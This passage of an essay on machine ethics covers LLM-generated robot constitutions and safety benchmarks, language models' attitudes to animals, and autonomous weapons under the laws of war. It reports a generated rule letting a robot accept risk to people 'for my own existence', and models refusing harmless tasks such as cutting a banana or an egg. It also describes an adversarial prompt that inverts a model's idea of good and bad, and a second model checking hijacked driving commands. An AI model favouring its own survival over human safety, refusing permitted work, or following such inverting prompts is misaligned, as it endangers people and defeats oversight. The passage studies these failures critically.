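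In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of building Asimov's laws into machines because nobody knew how to program a law written in English. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, and robot developers can now write much longer lists of rules than Asimov's.

### Rules generated from pictures

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write such lists, which they call robot constitutions. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, used the following procedure:

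1. Take an ordinary image of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. Have a vision-language model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a dining table, and have an image generator make it.
3. Have the first model imagine several jobs for a robot in that scene and write desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
4. Have it write rules that would prevent the undesirable instructions.

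The chainsaw picture produced a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. To assemble a constitution, the software goes through thousands of such rules and adds each one only if it doesn't repeat or conflict with those already chosen. Sermanet and colleagues also generated constitutions from a language model's memory of 824 works of science fiction. They used hospital injury reports to write test questions, but their published constitutions come from the pictures and the fiction.

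A language model also amends the rules. It invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, under Asimov's first law, a robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because cutting a patient injures her. The amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead, so it can operate. But it might also injure one person to spare two others, and people who believe in rights will want another rule to prevent that.

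Amending a constitution can also introduce exceptions that few people would approve. In one amended constitution, the robot should put safety first unless taking more risk would serve "a greater good for humanity or for my own existence". Another rule in the same constitution puts human safety above everything else. Someone who read only this rule might approve the robot without knowing that the exception allows it to endanger people for its own sake. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that rules can conflict and say that people should review every constitution carefully before use. They released their own only for research.

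### What the published rules protect

The published constitutions differ considerably in whom and what they cover.

| Constitution | People | Animals and plants | Property | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's three laws | Safety comes first | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A robot protects itself last |
| Shorter list from pictures | Avoid physical harm and distress | Not mentioned | Take special care around people's belongings | Avoid damage to itself; communicate with other robots |
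| Longer list from pictures | Prioritise safety and wellbeing | Prioritise "other living beings" too | Respect others' property | Protect itself and others from hazardous materials |
| Shorter list from fiction | Safety before efficiency | Don't treat "organic beings" as expendable | Not mentioned | Inherent worth if sentient |
| Longer list from fiction | Above all other goals | Before production efficiency | Try to repair damage it causes | Not expendable if sentient |

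The longer list generated from pictures mentions people and other living beings in the same sentence without ranking them. Taken literally, it covers even weeds and lice. A 306-line constitution, also generated from pictures, adds that the robot should care for plants and not damage them, which would prevent it from weeding. The rules generated from fiction refer to sentient beings, presumably because science fiction often features aliens and thinking machines. These rules would cover a robot that could suffer but give no special standing to one that couldn't, which is close to DeGrazia's view.

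Sermanet and colleagues also tested a constitution on live video calls, using a model to check spoken instructions against the rules. The model allowed one user to cut a banana and rejected using the knife on a hand. On other occasions it rejected cutting a banana because it classed bananas as fragile, and cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana refusal a lack of common sense but the egg refusal a moral judgment on which people disagree. Their description of the egg refusal is generous to the model, because eggs from a shop are usually unfertilised and people who refuse to eat them mostly object to how farmers treat hens. The model would have handled the egg better with a rule about suffering than with one about life.

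None of these constitutions specifies how much risk to a person is justified to save an animal's life. The longer list from fiction comes closest, because it puts human safety above all other goals. Taken literally, that rule allows no risk to a person for an animal's sake. A language model would probably not take it so literally, but then its training rather than the rule would determine how much an animal counted.

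### What the 84.3% score measures

The researchers test constitutions with a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. A typical question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove still on. The model must determine whether the instruction violates its constitution or, if it has none, whether the instruction is undesirable. Its score is the percentage of answers that match human judgments.

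Each constitution goes through the test twice. In the normal version, the model just answers. In the adversary version, a prompt tells it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still follow its constitution. The adversary version is meant to show how much protection the rules offer if somebody has corrupted the model.

| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
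| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles for the good of humanity | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Longer list from pictures | 84.0% | 65.1% | 74.5% |
| Longer list from fiction | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| Best constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best constitution is an amended list of 128 rules generated from pictures. Its average is far better than that of the model without rules, but most of the gap comes from the adversary version. That comparison is unfair because the model without rules must say what is undesirable right after being instructed to reverse its idea of what that means. In the normal version, the best constitution improves on no rules by only 4.1 percentage points. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, so chance probably also contributed to the best one's score. It is about 298,000 characters long,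 which makes it slow for a robot to process and hard for a person to check.

The benchmark seems to measure very little about animals. The nine principles, which Sermanet and colleagues adapted from work at Anthropic, include an instruction to be concerned only with human welfare, while the longer list based on pictures includes one to prioritise other living beings too. Yet models given the nine principles scored slightly better in the normal version. Either the models didn't apply these instructions, or few questions depended on them. Many questions can't, because the researchers based them on American hospital reports of injuries to people. A robot could therefore score very well and still have no reason to avoid harming animals.

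Written rules also need something to enforce them. In another test, Sermanet and colleagues assumed that an attacker had tricked a car's main model into giving a dangerous command, such as to drive into a pedestrian or off a bridge. A second model checked the command. Without rules or extra prompting, it caught 71.4% of the dangerous commands. Some of the generated constitutions raised this to 100%, as did a prompt without a constitution that asked the model to work through examples first and warned it that the situation was real. The test covered only seven driving situations, so it is encouraging but weak evidence that a separate check helps, and it doesn't show that the check needs a constitution.

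### Newer safety tests

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, released a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025. It has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, judge how severe it would be, and say how a proposed action would change the danger.
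- 287 short generated videos, in which the model has to recognise a risk to the person shown and find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- 164 pictures paired with a physical limit, such as a maximum weight. The model has to point to objects without choosing any that would break the limit.

The strongest models tested, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging actions, where the top score was 74%. When Jindal and colleagues showed the models videos instead of text, accuracy fell by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. Models also broke the rule about physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, even though they had been given it. If a model can't reliably apply a rule about what its gripper can hold, we should not assume that adding a sentence about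 animals to its constitution will protect them.

Like the first version, ASIMOV-2.0 tests how well models protect people. Its injury categories come from hospitals, and its video questions concern a human subject. It therefore tests whether a model can identify the risk of a pan burning a child, but not what the model would do if the pan were about to fall on either a child or a dog.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers how a model manages safety during a task and deals with uncertainty. According to the newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained*, it tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to use its tools and asks a person for help when it should. Asking could be a good response to an unclear ranking if there is time. A robot that finds a nest in a hedge can stop trimming and message its owner, but a car has no time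 to ask when a dog runs in front of it. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, adds that a good result on the new benchmark validates a model's behaviour under test conditions, but doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site.

### What models say about animals

If a robot has no rule about animals, or only a vague one, how it treats them depends largely on what its model has learned. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested what language models have learned by asking them about how people treat animals.

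The researchers first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write statements that express speciesism without being too blatant, and three reviewers checked them. The final set has 1,003 statements, more than half about meat. In one, the speaker loves a new pigskin jacket because it is soft and durable. In another, the speaker enjoys the thrill of shooting pheasants. They then asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong.

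On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. Llama 3.3 70B classified the largest share as morally wrong, about 53%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the smallest shares, 19%. That share wasn't consistently higher for newer models. Among the three Gemini models tested, it fell by about six percentage points with each version.

The 86% is weak evidence that the models can recognize speciesism, because every statement was speciesist by design. A model that called every statement speciesist, whatever its content, would have scored 100%. The 34% is hard to interpret without taking a side on whether the practices described are wrong. Many people would agree that a remark about a pigskin jacket gives little weight to pigs, and would see nothing wrong with it. Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that the models fail at moral evaluation rather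 than recognition. This follows only if the practices are wrong, or at least if society undervalues farm animals, as they argue.

Models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, compared with 38% for hunting, 30% for leather and 28% for meat. They condemned 69% of statements about rabbits but only 27% of those about sheep. Sheep don't appear to lack anything that would explain this gap. Western customs explain it much better, since many people keep rabbits as pets and campaign against fur, but eat lamb.

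The researchers found a similar division when they asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models approved or raised no objection 59.4% of the time on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to most of these prompts. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95% of the time. Some of those refusals may reflect company policies about disturbing content rather than how the models rank these animals. But a household robot whose model made the same distinction might take less care around a pet pig than around a dog.

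### One person or a hundred dogs

Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models three tests that psychologists had used on people. One was a questionnaire that scores speciesism out of 7, with items such as whether humans may use animals however they want. American adults had averaged about 3.6, while the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, so the models' answers were less speciesist than the average adult's.

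The second test came from Wilks and colleagues (2021), who had given it to 224 American adults and 249 children aged five to nine. Two boats are sinking, and a rescuer can save only one. In some dilemmas, one boat holds one person and the other holds 1, 2, 10 or 100 animals. In others, one boat holds one animal and the other holds several people. The animals are dogs in half of the dilemmas and pigs in the other half. Respondents can save either boat or say they can't decide.

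Choices involving larger groups count for more in the score. Each choice is worth log₂(2*x*) points, where *x* is the size of the larger group. Saving one person rather than one dog adds 1 point, and saving one person rather than 100 dogs adds about 7.6. Someone who always saved the people would score about 15, while a score of 0 would mean no preference.

Adults favoured humans over animals much more strongly than children did, and all seven models favoured humans even more strongly than adults did. The models nearly always saved one person, even when this meant letting 100 dogs or pigs drown. From this test alone, we might conclude that the models put humans first however much this harms animals.

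The third test, from Caviola and colleagues (2022), suggests otherwise. A human and a chimpanzee have the same deadly disease, and there is medicine for only one. Respondents are told that each has either high or low mental capacity and that both can suffer equally. They then choose a point on a seven-point scale from definitely saving the first to definitely saving the second, with a midpoint for no preference.

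| Choice | 296 American adults | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee of equal capacity | Favoured the human | All chose the midpoint |
| Chimpanzee of higher capacity than the human | Favoured the human | Five favoured the chimpanzee, two chose the midpoint |
| Human of higher capacity than the chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Six favoured the human, one chose the midpoint |
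| Two humans of unequal capacity | Slightly favoured the more capable | Nearly all strongly favoured the more capable |

The results seem to conflict, because the models let 100 dogs drown to save one person but wouldn't favour a human over a single chimpanzee with an equal mind. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' choices depend on mental capacity rather than species. The boat test doesn't specify mental capacity, so the models may treat the person as having much more of it than the dogs. The chimpanzee test removes this difference, and the models no longer favour the human.

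This explains the boats only if the models treat one person's greater capacity as outweighing 100 dogs, not just as a tiebreaker. They may do so, and some philosophers would agree with them. But the explanation doesn't fit the earlier results about pigs and rabbits. Pigs aren't clearly less capable than dogs, yet the models readily discussed eating pigs and refused to discuss eating dogs.

Another explanation is that the models responded to the emphasis in the question. If a question mentions mental capacity and almost nothing else, a model may infer that it should decide on that basis. The researchers say it is unclear whether the models would have relied equally on an irrelevant trait if the question had emphasised one. They also note that people usually live longer than dogs and may have others who depend on them. A chimpanzee can live for decades, so the difference in lifespan is much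 smaller in the third test.

A modified boat test could help distinguish these explanations. In this version, the person in the boat has the same mental capacity as a dog, and the question mentions this only in passing. If the models rank victims by mental capacity, they would have no preference between the person and one dog, and would save 100 dogs over the person. If they have learned a general rule to save humans, they would still save the person. If they follow the question's emphasis, their answers would change when the question makes the person's mental capacity more or less prominent.

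The models' preference for saving the more cognitively capable of two humans is more troubling than their choices about chimpanzees. A rescue robot that acted on this preference would leave someone with a severe cognitive disability in a burning building to save a cleverer person. Germany's ethics commission specifically prohibited distinctions based on mental constitution. People who think animals deserve more consideration may welcome the models' indifference between a human and an equally capable chimpanzee, but the same reliance on capacity may make the models discriminate between humans.

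### From answers to actions

A model's answers to a questionnaire are only indirect evidence of how a robot would behave. The models in the boat test received a clear written description and had time to produce an answer. A robot has to work out from a camera image that there is a dog, that the dog is in danger and that another movement is possible. The robot's action model may also have been trained differently from its reasoning model, and may never receive the question.

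The answers may not generalise even to other questions. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked each question in the three psychological tests 50 times but varied the wording little, so we know more about how consistent a model's answers are for one wording than across different wordings. The tests were also public, so the models may have learned from them in training which answers sound ethical. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so it did not cover Gemini 3.5 Flash, on which Google based its July 2026 reasoning model for robots. Condemnation of speciesism declined across the three earlier Gemini versions, which gives no reason for optimism about the later one, but three versions are too few to predict its answers.

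Tests on simulated robots come closer to showing how models act, although they mostly cover hazards rather than choices between victims. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 test by Yin and colleagues with 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. The agents refused 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested agents on 8,100 hazardous instructions organised by Asimov's three laws. Even models that were good at perceiving their surroundings refused almost none of these instructions.

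Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgment don't adequately show whether a robot's model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. A similar design could test how a model ranks victims. For instance, a simulated robot could carry a hot pan towards a table with a child on one side and a dog on the other, and researchers would record where it went rather than ask the model which of the two mattered more.

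## Civilians, combatants and surrendered fighters in the decisions of autonomous weapons

Armies, unlike the owners of cars and household robots, buy machines to hurt some people. Suppose an armed drone detects a soldier and a fruit seller beside a road. Both can suffer, and each would lose about as much by dying. Most people think that in a war the drone may attack the soldier but not the fruit seller. Sentience, mental capacity and species can't explain the difference.

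The roboticist Ronald Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a selected target without a person starting or confirming the attack. Accounts differ on whether armies already use such weapons. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely.

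### Why armies may attack soldiers but not civilians

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives the best-known explanation of why soldiers may be attacked and civilians may not. Walzer argues that everyone starts with a right not to be killed. A soldier loses this right by becoming dangerous to other people, which a civilian has not done. Guilt has little to do with it, so a conscript who hates the war is a legitimate target, while a newspaper editor who spent years calling for it is not. Walzer concludes that soldiers on both sides may kill one another, even if one side started the war unjustly. A soldier who surrenders is no longer dangerous and regains his immunity.

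Some civilians are harder to classify. Walzer would let an army attack workers in a tank factory while they are at work, because they make what soldiers need to fight. He would not let it attack people who make the soldiers' food, which soldiers need simply as human beings. This line is somewhat artificial, since a hungry army can't fight for long.

In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan rejects the basis of Walzer's account. A police officer who points a gun at a murderer endangers him, but this doesn't give him a right to shoot her. Similarly, McMahan argues, a soldier who defends her country against an unjust invasion does nothing to lose her right to life. In his view, people become liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat. The invaders therefore have no right to kill the defending soldiers, and a few civilians on the invaders' side might be liable. His example is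 the United Fruit Company executives who helped persuade the US government to overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954. He thinks killing most civilians would be unjustified because they bear far too little responsibility.

McMahan's moral argument seems stronger than Walzer's, but it would work poorly as instructions for a weapon. The software would have to determine who started the war unjustly and what choices each conscript had. Nearly every army also thinks its own cause is just, so a law that gave the just side more freedom to kill would in practice give it to everyone. McMahan himself wants the law to keep treating soldiers on both sides alike. An engineer can agree with him about morality and still have good reason to build a weapon that follows Walzer's rule.

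### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed version of these rules. The United States and Israel have not ratified it but accept many of its rules as binding customary law.

| Rule | Articles | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Aim only at combatants and military objectives |
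| Doubt | 50 | Treat a person as a civilian if it is doubtful whether they are one |
| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" |
| Precaution | 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful |
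| Fighters out of action | 41 | Not attack anyone who is captured, clearly surrendering, or incapacitated by wounds or sickness |
| Quarter | 40 | Never order that there be no survivors |

The rule of distinction forbids attackers to target civilians, while proportionality limits the harm they may cause civilians as a side effect. A drone may destroy a bridge even though a family beside it will probably die, provided that the deaths are not excessive. It may not kill the family to frighten the enemy into surrendering, even if this would end the war sooner and save more people. Software designed only to minimise deaths might attack the family, so its designer has to prohibit such attacks separately.

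Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. If a fruit seller fires a mortar in the morning, soldiers may shoot him while he does so, but the morning's attack alone doesn't permit them to shoot him once he has gone back to his stall. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses a different test in civil wars. Its *Civilian person* counts as civilians all those who belong neither to the state's armed forces nor to an organised armed group. A weapon's camera can detect a rifle but not whether the person carrying it belongs to such a group, and in many countries farmers carry rifles too.

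Article 41 protects a fighter whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of action. An army therefore can't excuse an attack just because its drone had no software to recognise white flags. The protection ends if the fighter tries to escape or commits a hostile act. It also doesn't cover a soldier who is merely asleep, because he isn't incapacitated by wounds or sickness.

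### Counting three bystanders

Suppose an autonomous drone finds a rocket launcher, which is a lawful target. The drone's missile would also kill three people standing nearby. The software estimates from their clothes and movements that each has a 0.3 chance of being a civilian. The commander has decided that destroying the launcher would justify at most one civilian death. This limit is invented for the example, because the Protocol contains no such numbers.

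expected civilian deaths = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9

On this count, the drone may fire. But under article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. That makes three civilians, so the drone must not fire.

Three is far too high as a forecast, since 100 such strikes would kill about 90 civilians, not 300. The presumption is useful because it gives armies an incentive to look. Under the expected count, an army that knew only that most people in an area were fighters could discount every bystander there by 70% without examining any of them. The presumption requires it to dispel the doubt first. If the drone waits ten minutes and sees all three people loading rockets, the civilian count falls to zero and the drone may attack.

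The expected count of 0.9 civilian deaths also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If the three people's identities are independent, the chance of killing at least two civilians, and so exceeding the commander's limit, is about 0.22. If they arrived together and are either all fighters or all civilians, the expected count is still 0.9, but the chance of exceeding the limit is 0.3, and doing so would mean killing three civilians.

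The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. If a 0.01 chance of being a civilian were enough, armies could hardly attack anybody. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Most people would call a 0.3 chance substantial, but a programmer has to choose an exact threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would protect someone with a 0.11 chance of being a civilian but not someone with a 0.09 chance. A programmer could make this cutoff less abrupt by counting each person below the threshold as a fraction of a civilian equal to that probability, instead of as zero.

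Some lawyers would apply the presumption of civilian status only when an attacker chooses whom to aim at, and would let commanders discount bystanders who may be fighters. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I contains no such exception. Even so, an attacker can use expected civilian deaths, weighted by the probability that each bystander is a civilian, to choose among lawful strikes. Without that weighting, a drone would rate a launcher near three probable fighters the same as one near three children. Article 57 requires attackers to choose the target that endangers civilians least when the military advantage is similar.

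### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype that checks a weapon's proposed attacks against the laws of war. Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) explains the idea behind it. Arkin first described the set of all lethal responses a robot could make, then added constraints based on the Geneva Conventions to separate the permissible ones from the rest. With the rocket launcher, the governor would work roughly like this:

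1. The drone's ordinary control software identifies the launcher and proposes to fire a missile at it.
2. The governor intercepts the proposal and compares it with constraints that people have written. Some prohibit attacks, for instance near a hospital. Others come from the mission's orders and require attacks on certain targets. The governor lets the proposal continue only if an order calls for the attack and nothing prohibits it.
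3. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and aiming point, and looks for a combination that would destroy the launcher with the least harm. It tolerates more harm for more important targets, up to limits that people have set.
4. If it finds an acceptable combination, it permits the drone to fire. Otherwise it replaces the proposal with the "null response", so that the drone does nothing.
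5. After blocking an attack, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission, and warns the operator of a possible violation.

The governor never proposes an attack, and the drone does nothing unless the governor gives permission. This is a sensible design because a missing order or an unexpected prohibition leads to inaction rather than a death. But the governor depends on information from the rest of the system, so if the drone mistakes a bus for a launcher, the governor will check whether the drone may attack a launcher.

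One of Arkin's scenarios came from Afghanistan in 2006, where a US drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. American officers held fire because their rules of engagement protected cemeteries. A governor with the same rule would also hold fire, but the rule would not protect mourners in an open field unless someone had written them into it.

Arkin and his colleagues showed that software can enforce rules in a simulation, but they did not show that it would do so in a war. Paul Hyman wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that it was unclear whether the US Defense Department would use the design. Arkin told him that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback.

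Arkin argues that robots don't have to follow the laws of war perfectly, only at least as well as soldiers do. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about 10% admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. The survey shows how badly soldiers can behave, but it doesn't measure how well robots would. Robots wouldn't kill out of anger or revenge. But some soldiers refuse orders to massacre a village, and a robot wouldn't refuse if its programmers had left out the relevant constraint.

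### Recognising surrender and judging excess

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, one of Arkin's main critics, argued that machines can't understand situations well enough to apply these rules. His examples were children forced by fighters to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. The ICRC has a similar worry about surrender. Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, told WGCU that machines can't understand contextual signals the way a human can, so the risk of misidentifying a target is incredibly high.

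A soldier might surrender by waving a white cloth, dropping his rifle or raising his hands, or only one hand if his other arm is broken. A man lying still in the grass could be a casualty or a sniper. Current vision-language models would handle many of these scenes better than any software that existed when Sharkey first raised the objection, so a flat claim that machines can't recognise surrender is less convincing than it was. But developers have few recordings of real surrenders to train on, and smoke or darkness could make the signals hard to see. The ASIMOV-2.0 results also give little reason for confidence, because models did much worse with videos than with written descriptions.

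Enemies may exploit whatever signal a machine accepts as surrender. Article 37 forbids soldiers from pretending to surrender in order to attack, and a human can sometimes sense that a surrender is fake. If a drone always spares people with raised hands, a whole platoon could cross a road with their hands up and then start shooting. If its programmers respond by requiring stronger evidence of surrender, the drone will kill more people who really are surrendering.

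In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said that it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. People steered these machines through a video link and recognised the surrender themselves. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because jamming cuts such links, so the weapons would be most useful where nobody could check whether a soldier was surrendering.

Judging whether civilian harm is excessive is difficult for a different reason. Sharkey argued that there is no objective way to weigh a military advantage against a civilian's life. People face this problem too, and two experienced commanders might well disagree about whether the rocket launcher is worth one death. One response is to have software estimate the harm to civilians, while officers estimate the military advantage and decide before the launch how much harm they would accept.

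Dividing the task this way should work reasonably well for a short attack on a warship far from other vessels. It is less suitable for a drone that flies over a town for a day. Article 57 requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The drone might detect that a school bus has stopped beside the launcher, but not that the enemy brigade 30 miles away has surrendered, which makes the launcher hardly worth destroying. This objection supports strict limits on where and how long such weapons may operate, but not a ban on all of them.

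### Whether a robot must take more risks

In 1918, the British soldier Frank Richards was helping to clear cellars in a French village. The safest method was to throw bombs down the steps and look inside afterwards. Because civilians were hiding in some of the cellars, he and another soldier shouted a warning first, although a German inside could have used the warning to shoot first. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Walzer tells this story to show that soldiers should accept some danger to protect civilians.

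We can extend Walzer's view to robots:

1. Soldiers must accept some extra danger to themselves to spare civilians.
2. The main limit on this duty is that soldiers' own lives matter.
3. A robot has no life that matters for its own sake.
4. Therefore, an army must expose a robot to more danger than it would a soldier in order to spare civilians.

Arkin accepts this conclusion and counts it as an advantage of robots. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement in a doorway because waiting could kill him, but a robot can go in and look.

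Suppose sending a £40,000 robot in reduces the chance of killing a civilian from 0.2 to 0.02, but gives an enemy a 0.5 chance of destroying it. The army would expect to lose £20,000 to prevent 0.18 expected deaths, or about £111,000 for each civilian saved. British transport planners value preventing one road death at about £2 million. An army that thought the robot too expensive to risk would be valuing a foreign civilian's life at a small fraction of that.

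Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about the ethics of Israel's fight against terrorism, reject the first premise in some circumstances. They think a state has a stronger duty to protect its own soldiers, who are citizens in uniform, than to protect civilians outside its control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied that this protects soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk. But both sides should agree about the robot in the doorway, because it has no citizen inside to protect.

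The second premise is less secure, because other people may depend on the robot. If an enemy destroys a robot that is guarding a platoon, soldiers may die. The army may then protect the robot for their sake, though it should count only the danger its loss would create for them, which might be small. Enemies will also learn that the robot waits for a second look and will shoot while it waits. If robots lose too many fights this way, commanders may go back to shelling the house, which would be worse for whoever is in the cellar.

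A robot that can safely wait before firing will do so only if its army programs it to, and keeping soldiers out of danger doesn't automatically make an army more careful. During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. No NATO airman died in combat, but Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians, some of them refugees whose vehicles the pilots had mistaken for a military convoy. The crews of armed drones face no danger from the people they watch, yet drone strikes have killed many civilians.

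### The dignity of lawful targets

None of these arguments would protect an enemy soldier who is armed, awake and fighting. Peter Asaro, Christof Heyns and Robert Sparrow think that a machine would wrong even him by deciding to kill him. He would be no worse off than if a rifleman had shot him, so the complaint is that the machine wrongs him without doing him any additional harm. As the UN's expert on unlawful killings, Heyns reported to its Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines are neither moral nor mortal, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

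1. To respect a person whom we kill, somebody has to recognise him as a human being and decide that there is enough reason to kill him.
2. A machine can't recognise anyone as a human being in this sense, even if it can label him "human".
3. If a weapon selects its own targets, nobody else makes this decision about him.
4. Therefore, the weapon's users wrong him, even if the law allowed them to kill him.

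This argument would still apply if the weapons had better cameras, because it doesn't depend on their making mistakes. Sparrow, drawing on Thomas Nagel, adds that even enemies owe one another a minimal kind of recognition. A soldier who shoots another soldier is still responding to him as a person and could in principle be moved to spare him, whereas someone facing an autonomous drone has nobody to appeal to.

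Critics often reply that many people in wars die without this sort of recognition. Gunners, for example, shell a wood without knowing who is in it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that an autonomous weapon threatens its victims' dignity more than conventional bombing does. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunners at least decided to attack the people in that wood that day. The argument then depends largely on its third premise. If a commander sends a drone to attack one trench in the next five minutes, she has decided to attack the people in it about as much as a gunner would have. If she sends it to find and kill fighters anywhere in a province over the next month, it is much harder to say that she has decided anything about the particular people who die.

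Human killers are also often disrespectful. Some soldiers shoot people they hate or regard as vermin, and it is hard to see why a victim should prefer this to being killed by a machine. At most, the argument shows that a human decision makes respect possible.

The hardest question for Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow is how much civilian harm they would accept to avoid killing by machine. Suppose soldiers would kill 20 civilians in a series of raids, while robots would kill 10. Unless the combatants' dignity has strict priority over civilians' lives, saving enough civilians would justify violating it, and 10 seems a plausible number. This objection is hypothetical, because nobody has yet shown that robots would halve civilian deaths. The dignity argument gives us a real reason not to let machines choose human targets, but it probably would not outweigh saving many lives if robots were well established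 to do so.

### Lavender and fixed allowances

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published claims by six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army had used in Gaza. According to the officers, it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army knew that it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man. Two said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

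The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts examine each target independently and that officers assess proportionality for each strike. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. The army told the newspaper that its rules had changed but remained lawful. The newspaper's report supports the claim that the army allowed a set number of civilian deaths per strike more than it supports the claims about how officers used Lavender.

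According to the officers, Lavender recommended targets, people approved them, and crews carried out the strikes. Although Lavender was not a robot, an army would have to give an ethical governor numbers like the reported allowances. A fixed maximum can be a useful safeguard if someone also judges whether each attack is worth the deaths it would cause. If the maximum replaces that judgment, it permits 20 deaths whether the militant is planning an attack tomorrow or has not fought for months. The army's defence therefore depends heavily on whether officers really judged each attack individually.

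If the officers' claims are true, human approval can also mean very little. Someone who looks at a name for 20 seconds has formally decided to kill a person, but has hardly considered that person in the way Asaro thinks they should.

### Animals and the environment

The law of war protects animals mostly as property or as part of the environment. Additional Protocol I doesn't define their status, but a farmer's cow is most naturally a civilian object, like his tractor. An attacker may not target the cow, and must count harm to her as damage to a civilian object when judging proportionality. A mule that carries ammunition can be a military objective. Article 54 mentions livestock, but only among the things that armies may not destroy in order to deny civilians food.

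Protection for fighters out of action also covers only persons. Article 41 does not forbid a robot to shoot a guard dog that can no longer bite anyone because its leg is broken. A stray dog has even less protection, because it may not be anyone's property. On Kant's view this would be defensible as long as it didn't make soldiers crueller to people, but if animals count for their own sake, the law leaves out the main victim. In *Animals in the International Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), edited by Anne Peters, Jérôme de Hemptinne and Robert Kolb, lawyers propose giving animals more protection as sentient beings.

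Article 35 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids armies to use a method of warfare if its purpose or foreseeable result is "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and the diplomats who drafted the article mostly understood "long-term" to mean decades. A drone could burn down a wood full of nesting birds without coming close to this threshold. Article 55 repeats the standard and links it to the health or survival of the human population, but article 35 doesn't mention people, so a court could read article 35 as protecting nature for its own sake.

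An engineer who does only what the law requires would have no reason to make a weapon avoid a flock of sheep, apart from their value to the farmer. A commander could still add a rule to protect them. Holding fire for a minute until the flock has crossed the road would often put the army at no disadvantage.

### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

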